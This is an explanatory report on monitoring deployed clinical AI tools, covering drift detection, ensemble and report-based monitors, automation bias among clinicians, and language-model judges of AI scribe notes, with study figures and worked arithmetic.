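# Using AI tools to monitor clinical AI for safety problems over time

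## Clinical AI after deployment and the case for automated monitoring

Clinical AI is software built on machine learning that hospitals and clinicians use in patient care. Its developers fit a statistical model to past examples, such as scans with known diagnoses, and the model produces an output for each new patient. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of US hospitals ran predictive AI inside their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before.

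After a hospital deploys a clinical AI system, someone has to check that it works there and continues to work. Clinicians cannot read every output, so researchers and hospitals have begun using other software to do some of the checking. A monitor is any automated tool that inspects a deployed clinical AI system and reports on it. A flag is the mark a monitor puts on a single output that seems suspect.

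### What the tools produce

Most regulated clinical AI products read images. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 marketing authorizations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Products that read images typically return a label or a score, such as bleeding or no bleeding in the brain, or a suspicion category for a mammogram. About a quarter of the authorizations cover ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging systems with built-in AI that users may not notice.

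Risk-scoring software uses the vital signs, laboratory results and history in a patient's health record to estimate the probability of events such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or readmission. About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI use it for inpatient risks of this kind.

The newer tools use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model writes by making that prediction repeatedly, and its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right. An AI scribe uses such a model to turn the conversation in a consulting room into a draft note. Other products draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to check, or answer patients directly as chatbots.

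An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text. The language model picks an action, and the surrounding program carries it out through a tool (a search of the health record, a dose calculator, the ordering system) and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. The final output may be an order for a drug or a scan.

Some of these outputs are harder to check than others. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient. But a note contains dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong, and nothing in the note shows what was left out. An agent's order may take effect before anyone has looked at it.

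### Why authorization does not settle later safety

Of the 1,614 authorizations, 96% came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that this route does not require a forward-looking test of clinical effectiveness. They searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025, and could link 34 to a registered trial and 3 to a study of outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission. The lack of trials leaves hospitals with little evidence for judging these devices, but it does not prove a lack of oversight, because the FDA also holds monitoring information that it does not publish.

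Even a good test before authorization measures performance only on the patients and machines included in the test. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that replaces its 1.5-tesla MRI machines with 3-tesla ones. The images change, so an algorithm's accuracy can drop even though the algorithm stays the same. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, collected similar cases from published studies. False positives varied with the scanner's manufacturer and with image artifacts. Performance shifted when laboratory assays, the age mix of patients or the source of admissions changed, and during the COVID-19 period. Local pathogens and clinical practice also change.

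Makers also release new versions of the software, and the FDA now accepts plans in which they describe future modifications in advance. A hospital may therefore be running a different version from the one researchers tested.

The effect can be large. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that scored above 0.95 on public datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sick from well. In several hospitals it scored about 0.70, and it stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks. Most of the loss came with the move into hospitals rather than over time, so a monitor that used the first week as its baseline would have reported a stable tool. Performance does not always decline. One study in the El Arab review followed a model in real time, with its outputs hidden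 from clinicians, and found that its performance held steady while the clinical context changed.

Recalls and injury reports catch only some of the safety problems in clinical AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. The rates could be lower because AI devices are safer, or because missed findings on scans are seldom reported as device faults, since post-market surveillance covers malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths but not accuracy.

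### How to score a monitor

Suppose a clinic's scribe drafts 1,000 notes in a week, and a panel of physicians compares each note with the recording of the visit. The panel's verdicts are the reference standard, the best available record of the correct answer. The panel finds 50 faulty notes and 950 sound ones. A monitor reads the same notes without seeing the verdicts and flags 40 of the faulty notes and 95 of the sound ones, for a total of 135.

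- Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the monitor flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real fault: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

The last figure depends on how common faults are. If the scribe improves and only 10 notes in 1,000 are faulty, the monitor, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, flags 8 faulty notes and 99 sound ones. Its positive predictive value falls to about 7%, and staff open about 13 notes to find one fault. A report of a monitor's accuracy is therefore hard to use if it leaves out how often faults occurred.

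The same arithmetic applies to the clinical tool, which detects disease rather than faults. More than half of US hospitals had deployed the Epic Sepsis Model. In one evaluation that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

All of this assumes that a reference standard exists. A sepsis diagnosis comes within days, but a cancer that an image reader missed may take years to appear, and no one knows whether a note was right unless someone checks it.

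### Automation bias

At present the main check on most of these outputs is the clinician who receives them. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that clinicians find omissions hard to spot, because they have to notice what is absent. Clinicians also vary widely in how often they correct drafts. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% corrected nearly all of the drafts and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. In the same survey, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

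Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It shows up as errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The clearest experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category beside each. The researchers told them that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, accuracy collapsed:

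| Experience of reader | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product was fictional and its error rate was high, so the figures do not carry over to a working clinic, but other research supports the direction of the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, and wrong advice made them less accurate than people working unaided. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, and that the software's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes raise trust in a wrong answer. Training in AI may not protect physicians either. *The unintended negative consequences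 of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when the language model they used was wrong.

A clinician's signature is weak evidence that an AI scribe's draft is correct. A hospital that counts uncorrected drafts as correct will overestimate the scribe's accuracy, especially when the errors are plausible enough for clinicians to miss.

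### How much monitoring takes place

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review's finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. That figure counts only prospective post-market surveillance studies reported in public summaries, which the reviewers found for 62 of 692 devices. Makers may do more than their summaries disclose, or may never finish the studies they announced. The share may also have changed, because the FDA's list has more than doubled since the review and the FDA said in 2025 draft guidance that makers should have a performance monitoring plan.

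*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.1% of hospitals conducted post-implementation evaluation and monitoring in 2024. This is the figure usually cited for hospitals, and Conteh and colleagues repeat it as if the other hospitals did no monitoring. Chang and colleagues' analysis of the same American Hospital Association survey shows that the figure counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 58% did so, another 20% monitored some or a few, and 18% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they monitored none.

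That is a better picture than 58.1% alone suggests, but the difference is smaller than it seems. About half of the hospitals answered the survey, usually through a chief information officer. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the question as asking what proportion of predictive models the hospital had evaluated with its own data. It did not cover scribes, chatbots or agents. Hospitals could also give the same answer whether they evaluated models in a spreadsheet once a year or with an automated check every day. Other checks are becoming more common. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that tested them for bias rose from about 45% to 57%. Small, rural and independent hospitals are slower to adopt the tools and less likely to report local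 accuracy and bias checks.

There is even less published evidence from live monitoring. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records for their July 2026 review and kept 18 studies. Only a small share of those followed a system in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. The rest tested monitoring methods on stored data, ran models silently, probed weaknesses before deployment or described governance. All the studies of language models were done before deployment. Two months earlier, the same team's *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring but offered no settled methods, no agreed threshold for action and little evidence from systems in routine care. The July search left out preprints, regulatory databases and vendors' documents, so it probably missed work by some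 hospitals and companies. Even so, most advice on monitoring clinical AI is based on reasoning and retrospective tests.

### The case for automation and the case against

The strongest argument for automating some of this monitoring is the volume of notes, which a language model can read in seconds each. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in two months. Physicians formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%, for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented content and bias. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, one person would need about 566 hours, or 14 working weeks, to give every note from this one small pilot a second reading.

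Speed matters as much as cost. Dolin and colleagues describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline. They add that occasional manual checks of overall accuracy can miss a failure confined to one group of patients, because the average hides it. They propose a set of formal statistical tests for predictive models only. They deliberately exclude generative models because they consider monitoring unsolved even in the simpler predictive case.

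Critics object that automated monitoring measures the software when medicine should measure what happens to patients. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which compares AI oversight with drug surveillance, warns that focusing only on algorithmic performance plays down the people around the system. It cites a study of an eye-disease detector in Thai clinics that examined how the tool affected patients and how nurses made decisions with it. An accurate tool can still fail if its alerts arrive at the wrong time or if staff stop thinking for themselves when it gives no alert, and inspecting its outputs would reveal neither problem. For infections in intensive care, *From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions* calls for surveillance of missed bloodstream infections and relapses alongside the tool's own metrics.

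The critics are right about what should count in the end, and three devices in 1,357 is a poor record. But patient outcomes are a poor warning signal because they come late and depend on many things besides the software. They can also mislead. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which successful models appeared to get worse because clinicians had acted on the warnings and prevented the predicted events. Clinicians are also subject to the automation bias described above. It is probably sensible to use a monitor to choose where people look first, provided it is good at choosing, and to use clinicians and patient outcomes to test whether its flags mattered.

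How well automated monitoring must work, and what it must detect, depends on what a hospital or regulator wants to know. One question is whether the clinical tool is becoming less safe, which requires measurement over time, often before the correct answers are available. Another is whether the tool is what its maker says it is. That depends partly on its training data and version history, which may leave only faint traces in its outputs. A third is whether the tool can report its own problems well enough for its statements about its errors or uncertainty to deserve any weight. A fourth is whether its outputs would reveal in time that someone had built or altered it to harm patients, or that it had acquired such an aim in training.

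## Detecting change when the correct answer is not yet known

Confirmed diagnoses often arrive late or not at all, so a hospital checking whether a clinical AI tool is getting worse usually starts by measuring the tool's inputs and outputs, which are available the same day. Monitoring of tools that read images or calculate risk scores therefore tends to begin with drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy.

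### Three kinds of drift

Take a tool that reads 1,000 head CT scans a month and flags 50 of them for intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull.

The inputs to a clinical AI tool can change without making the tool less accurate. For example, a hospital might buy a scanner that produces thinner slices, which shifts the statistics of the images, while the tool continues to flag the right patients.

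The tool's outputs can also change even if it receives the same kind of scans. For example, the maker might release an update with a lower threshold, after which the tool flags 80 scans in 1,000 instead of 50. The extra 30 might be small bleeds that it used to miss, or false alarms.

The relation between the input and the correct answer can also change. Suppose the hospital decides that old, healing bleeds should count as positive. The scans look the same as before and the tool flags the same 50, but some of the scans it doesn't flag now count as misses.

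Dolin and colleagues use the standard statistical names for these changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of the input x changes while the probability of the correct answer y given x stays the same, as with the new scanner. In concept drift, the probability of y given x changes while the distribution of x stays the same, as with the healing bleeds. In label shift, their remaining category, the distribution of y changes because a disease becomes more or less common, but each disease still looks the same on a scan. During a flu season, for example, a chest X-ray tool flags more scans because more people are ill, even though nothing is wrong with the tool.

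Neither a drift alarm nor its absence is enough to show whether a clinical AI tool is safe. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and on artificial changes. They found that monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its data, and that detection depended heavily on sample size and on the patients' features. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 paper on chest X-ray monitors, distinguishes detection from relevance and harm in its title. Software may detect a shift that has no bearing on the tool's task, and even a relevant shift may do no harm.

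### Comparing distributions over time

The simplest check compares this month's outputs with those from a reference period. The monitor sorts the tool's scores into bins, works out what share of scans falls into each bin, does the same for the reference period, and reduces the difference to one number. One such number is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

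Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares in bin x in the two periods. The result is zero when the distributions match and grows as they part. It has two awkward properties. KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), and the result becomes infinite if Q has an empty bin where P does not. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with M, the average of the two:

$$JS(P\|Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|M)+\tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M)$$

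With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose a tool flagged 10% of scans in the reference month and 20% this month. Then P is (0.9, 0.1), Q is (0.8, 0.2) and their average, M, is (0.85, 0.15). KL(P‖M) is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.15), or about 0.016, and KL(Q‖M) is about 0.013. The divergence is half their sum, about 0.014, which looks tiny even though the share of scans flagged has doubled.

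In *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023), Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues applied the JS divergence to 3,993 chest X-rays from one imaging clinic. Three commercial tools checked the X-rays for consolidation, the whitening of lung tissue that pneumonia causes. Up to May 2020, the divergence between consecutive periods stayed between 0.02 and 0.18 for all three tools. It rose to between 0.44 and 0.51 in June 2020, which the team treats as the start of the first COVID-19 wave.

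That is a large and real change in outputs, but it is hard to say what a hospital should have concluded from it. If more patients had consolidation, a perfect tool's outputs would have changed too. The team, who work for the vendor CARPL.ai, had no reference standard, and without one, the same number can come from a tool that correctly finds more pneumonia or from one that has broken. Their 20% tolerance is also generous. If it means a divergence of 0.20, as they apply it to most of their results, the doubling of flags in the example above would fall within it.

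### What Mayo Clinic's monitoring found

Mayo Clinic also uses the JS divergence, alongside much cruder counts that revealed many of the problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that the clinic built and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs, measure them or clean up images. The team released the first in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024.

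Software checks the algorithms every day and emails the IT staff if one has crashed or used too much memory. Every week, the team reviews how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the patients or scanner settings now differ from those in the development data. A scanner model that is new to the system triggers an alert. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in full and asks its users what they think of it.

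Two algorithms' weekly run counts fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text label that MRI scanners attach to a series of images, so the routing software no longer recognized the images the algorithm needed. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate, and the team retired it because a substitute was already in use. Before 2024, the team often learned of such gaps from radiologists waiting for results.

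An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often through 2024. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure looked unique until the annual review, when the team traced most of them to a new type of CT scanner, and then to the very large images and thin slices that the scanner often produced. The team stopped sending those images to the algorithm and began work on a new model.

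Cook and colleagues report no case in which an algorithm kept running but quietly lost accuracy. There may have been none, or such losses may be harder to see. For three of the 17 algorithms, the team has something close to a reference standard, because specialists correct the outlines and the system saves the corrections. For nine others, the system captures neither specialists' corrections nor formal verdicts from radiologists, and the team depends on users to submit a ticket when they notice an error.

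### Disagreement with other models

A hospital can also have other software read the same scan. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe the ensemble monitoring model, which their group at Stanford built to do this for brain hemorrhage. It doesn't need access to the internals of the commercial tool it monitors, which matters because most vendors sell closed products.

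The group trained five submodels with different designs to do the same task as the tool. For each scan, the monitor calculates the percentage of submodels that agree with the tool's answer. Based on this score, the radiologist can have more confidence in the answer than usual, about the same, or less. A low score is a prompt to look again or ask a colleague.

Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that Fang and colleagues tested the method on nearly 3,000 studies, using an FDA-cleared tool. When the tool had reported a bleed, the gain in accuracy from the warnings clearly outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeding was. When the tool had reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly where bleeding was common, but false alarms often outweighed the gain where it was rare. Fang and colleagues give no figures for the false alarms in the brief,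 but some arithmetic shows why the two cases differ.

For a realistic tool, take one that Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, measured at Emory University. It caught 81.5% of bleeds and correctly passed 97.4% of scans without one. Give it 1,000 scans of which 50 show a bleed, and add a monitor that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

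| Tool's answer | Scans | Wrong answers | Monitor's flags | Flags that point to a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 65 | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| No bleed | 935 | 9 | 100 | 7 |

A radiologist who follows up the flags finds a real error about five times in six in the top row, but only 7 times in 100 in the bottom row. However, the bottom row contains the missed bleeds, which are the errors a hospital would most like to catch.

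Each new use of the method needs its own labeled scans to train the submodels, although the gains leveled off once about a quarter of the Stanford dataset was used for training. Four or five submodels worked best. Performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data included few people from some groups.

Venugopal and colleagues tested a version that needs no training by comparing the main tool with two commercial rivals. Their results suggest that agreement between tools should not be read as accuracy. In June 2020, the divergence between the main tool and one rival suddenly fell from 0.515 to 0.173. The team suspects that the rival had been reporting too much consolidation, and that the pandemic made its answers right more often. If so, agreement rose even though neither tool had improved.

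### Agreement between clinicians and the tool

When radiologists accept or reject the tool's answers, a monitor can track the acceptance rate. A falling rate may mean the tool is getting worse, while a rising rate may mean radiologists have stopped checking its answers.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this at two British National Health Service (NHS) sites, as part of a platform that also monitors inputs and outputs. "Federated" means that the images stay at each hospital and only summary figures leave. The team ran 898 stored chest X-rays through two commercial tools at one site and 564 at the other. Four readers at each site then reviewed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. A reader could accept the tool's output only by agreeing with every finding in it.

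At the first site, where the readers were experienced radiographers, agreement began at about 72% and did not rise. At the second site, where they were senior trainee radiologists, agreement rose with each session, from about 71% in the first to 83% in the tenth, as estimated by the fitted model. The trend was statistically significant for the group (p = 0.02), but no individual reader moved outside the range the team had set for normal variation. One reader came close to the upper limit, and another drifted downward.

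The readers at the second site may have grown complacent, or they may have learned correctly when to trust the tool. The team did not sort the cases by difficulty, so later sessions could have contained easier X-rays. The trainees also fitted their reading around clinical work and on-call shifts, while the radiographers had dedicated sessions. Luis and colleagues accept that without the correct answers they cannot tell automation bias from well-placed trust. In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, Haris Shuaib omits that caveat and writes that one site "showed higher automation bias". Shuaib is an author of the study and runs Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS. The study does not support his claim. To support it, the team would have needed to include outputs they knew were wrong and count how many the readers accepted, as the mammogram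 experiment in the previous section did.

FAMOS also monitors inputs and outputs. To monitor inputs, the platform turned each X-ray into a list of numbers and marked those that lay far from the average. It marked 78 of 898, and Luis and colleagues attribute 90% of these to real problems of image quality, mostly poor positioning. But they set the threshold using the same X-rays, at a level that roughly a tenth of them would exceed. The monitor would therefore have marked some 80 images whether or not anything had changed, so the result supports using it to filter out bad images but is little evidence that it can detect drift. To monitor outputs, the team tracked the rate of each finding with control charts and got four alarms, for findings such as a mass in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor had updated its software. The team acknowledges that chance may explain some of the alarms, because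 it tested so many findings at once.

The study showed that the technical system works, with results appearing on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image came in. Because it was a simulation on stored images, it could not show whether an alarm would arrive in time to prevent harm, whether anyone would act on it, or how readers behave when a patient's care depends on the answer. The platform also deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, so the team lost the input and output records for the second site before they could analyze them.

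### Taking the answer from the radiologist's report

A radiologist eventually writes a report for most scans, and that report can be used to check the AI tool's output. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing the two by hand was fairly common, although ten participants were not yet monitoring at all. A language model can help do this at scale by reading each finished report and answering a fixed question, such as whether the radiologist describes a hemorrhage. A program then compares that answer with the tool's output and sends disagreements to a person.

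The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a national registry, Assess-AI, on this principle. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labeled it, and acknowledge that language models can invent findings and be overconfident. Hospitals remove patients' identities from the reports before submitting them, and receive the rate at which each tool agrees with the reports, along with the rates at similar hospitals. The registry covered twelve uses by 2026, from brain hemorrhage to misplaced tubes (ACR, 2026). Uptake began slowly, with four health systems fully connected and dozens more joining, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

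The accuracy of the extraction depends on which reports it is tested on. At Emory, Chavoshi and colleagues used 400 reports to refine their instructions to the language model GPT-4o, then tested them on 100 that senior radiologists had labeled. The model detected 96% of the hemorrhages and correctly labeled 97% of the reports without one. The team then used it to label a year of scans. After they excluded uncertain and post-operative cases, 48,208 scans remained, of which 3,136 had a hemorrhage. Measured against those labels, the commercial tool's sensitivity was 81.5%, well below the 93.6% recorded in its FDA clearance. It did worst on older bleeds, detecting 66.8% of chronic and 69.2% of subacute ones, and it detected 75.2% of small ones.

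Some of that gap may come from the labels, because when a disease is rare, even a very good extractor can make a tool look worse than it is. If the language model had mislabeled 3% of the roughly 45,000 reports without a bleed, it would have produced about 1,350 false hemorrhage labels, and nearly all of them would have counted as misses by the tool. The tool had only about 580 recorded misses in total, so the true error rate was probably lower than 3%. But an unknown share of those 580 could still be mistakes in reading the report.

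Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, had nine language models read the reports of 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of them, chosen mainly because the language models and the hemorrhage tool had disagreed. They judged 14% of these too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best of the nine models found 85% of the hemorrhages and wrongly reported a hemorrhage in 28% of the negative reports. These figures understate ordinary performance because they come from the hardest reports. One recurring error was counting a scalp bruise as bleeding inside the skull, which the team traced to the wording of their instructions.

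They also scored the hemorrhage tool against labels from different sets of language models, using a correlation where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tool scored 0.571 against the majority vote of all nine models and 0.522 against GPT-4o alone. The difference was statistically significant, even though the tool and the scans were the same. A hospital that replaced its language model halfway through a year could easily mistake the resulting change in score for drift in the tool.

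Reviewing only the head CTs that a tool marked positive for a bleed can reveal its false alarms, but not the bleeds it missed. AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* covers an exercise with 332,809 head CTs. Flanders and colleagues point out that all 200 scans reviewed by hand were ones the tool had marked positive.

### Separate tests for changed data and lost accuracy

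Labels from reports are cheap but somewhat unreliable, while expert labels are slow and expensive to get. Because reliable labels are scarce, Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals test separately whether the data have changed and whether the tool has got worse, with an explicit limit on each test's false alarm rate.

The data test starts from the hypothesis that patients and scans before and after deployment come from the same distribution, and rejects it if the two samples differ by more than chance would allow. The performance test starts from the hypothesis that

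$$M_{t_0}-M_{t_1}\le\tau$$

where M is a measure such as accuracy at the two times and τ is the largest loss that the hospital is prepared to tolerate. A hospital can also test whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, whatever it was at the start.

It makes sense to keep the two tests separate because they require such different amounts of labeling. A test for a change in inputs needs no correct answers and can run continuously, although with enough scans it will detect differences that do not matter. The performance test needs labels, often many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 160 confirmed bleeds from each period. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, that means labeling more than 3,000 randomly chosen scans per period, even with τ set at zero.

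Dolin and colleagues propose ways to use fewer labels. Experts can label the cases that models are least certain about. Billing codes, laboratory results or early readmissions can stand in for outcomes that take longer to arrive. Testers can analyze the data as they accumulate, correcting for repeated testing, and stop early if the answer is clear. They also propose a test of where a tool's errors fall, which can detect a decline in one group of patients even when average performance holds steady.

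The scheme's weakness is that it tests for lost performance only after finding evidence that the data have changed. Concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so detecting it requires labels from the start, as the scheme's own test for concept drift does. A hospital that labeled scans only after a label-free alarm, to save money, would miss the healing bleeds in the example above. It would probably do better to label a small random sample every month, whether or not there has been an alarm.

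### An error that everyone shares

The tool, all five submodels and the radiologist could all miss the same thin bleed along the outer surface of the brain. Fang and colleagues found that their monitor tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that closely mimic bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult.

When the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, a comparison of distributions includes the case as one more negative scan among hundreds, and if the tool has always missed such bleeds, there is no change to detect. The ensemble monitoring model is worse than no monitor here, because all five submodels agree with the tool and the resulting score of 100% gives the radiologist a reason to be more confident in a wrong answer. The acceptance rate counts the case as agreement. A language model correctly extracts "no hemorrhage" from the report, so the registry records the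 tool's answer as correct. Dolin and colleagues' method for saving labels also fails if it selects cases on which models disagree, because the models agree on this one.

The radiologist's mistakes are also not independent of the tool's. At the 14 hospitals Flanders and colleagues studied, the radiologists could see the tool's result while they dictated their reports. If automation bias grows, more reports will repeat the tool's errors, and a monitor that relies on those reports will make the tool appear to improve.

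Catching such an error requires evidence that is independent of both the tool and the first reader. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests one source, for a future in which software reports normal X-rays alone: radiologists would read a random selection of the X-rays it had called normal. The same audit could work for head CTs if the second reader saw neither the tool's answer nor the first report. However, a random sample can easily miss rare errors. If one in 1,000 negative scans is a shared miss, a sample of 300 has about a one-in-four chance of including one, and the second reader still has to spot it. Patients' later scans are another source of evidence. A patient who returns a week later with a larger bleed provides a correct answer that did not depend on the first scan, and a hospital that links later scans to earlier ones can count how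 often the tool, the submodels and the radiologist were all wrong about the same scan.

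## Language models as judges of clinical text

In the previous section, researchers used language models to answer one fixed question about each radiologist's report, such as whether it described a bleed. An AI scribe's note or a chatbot's answer has no single finding to extract, so researchers instruct a separate large language model, called an LLM judge, to assess the whole text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used LLM judges: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

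### How a judge works

The judge receives a prompt containing the source material, the output to assess and a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. For a scribe's note, the source is the transcript of the visit. For a summary of a patient's record, it is the earlier notes, and for a chatbot's answer, it may be the hospital's approved advice. The prompt also specifies whether the judge should score one text on a scale, compare two texts and pick the better one, or return a pass or fail. To flag individual notes, a hospital needs a pass or fail, or a score with a cutoff.

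Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks. She takes 10 mg of ramipril a day for her blood pressure, and she mentions that penicillin once gave her hives. The doctor thinks the ramipril is causing the cough, switches her to 50 mg of losartan and asks her to come back in a month. The scribe drafts this note:

> Dry cough for three weeks. Takes ramipril 5 mg daily. Cough likely a side effect. Stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg daily. Review in one month.

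A judge gets the transcript, the note and a rubric that requires the transcript to support every statement in the note. It should fail the note, with a reason such as "the note gives the ramipril dose as 5 mg, but the patient said 10 mg". The note also leaves out the penicillin allergy, but the rubric doesn't cover omissions. If the scribe had got the dose right, the same judge should have passed the note. Adding a line to the rubric saying that nothing important may be missing works much less well than one would expect, as the experiments below show.

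Some teams use a jury of several models. In the simplest kind, each model votes separately and the majority wins. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a test outside medicine in which a panel of smaller models matched human verdicts better than GPT-4 alone and cost less. In another kind, the models discuss the text before settling on a verdict, which can make the verdict worse. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), two judges each gave a summary 5 out of 5 for organization after such a discussion, and the coordinating model accepted that score. The physicians' median score was 3, and a single judge working alone also gave it a 3.

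### Studies in which judges agreed with physicians

Croxford and colleagues' main result is often cited as evidence for using language models as judges. They used 40 AI-written summaries of patients' records that physicians had already scored with a nine-part rubric that included accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The judge received the same notes, summaries and rubric as the physicians. The team ran it seven times and compared its median scores with the medians of seven human evaluators. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human scores. This measure is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores agree no better than chance. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while a physician took about 10 minutes. Some of the authors work for Epic Systems, which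 makes electronic health record software.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge at Mayo Clinic on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and a chatbot. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 132 invented questions, then made no further changes to it. Two physicians independently sorted each real exchange into one of four categories, by whether the question was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot had handled it properly. The judge chose the physicians' final category 93.1% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.852. It flagged 322 of the 357 faulty answers, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and 50 of the 928 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 94.6%, but that figure is the share of sound answers that the judge passed.

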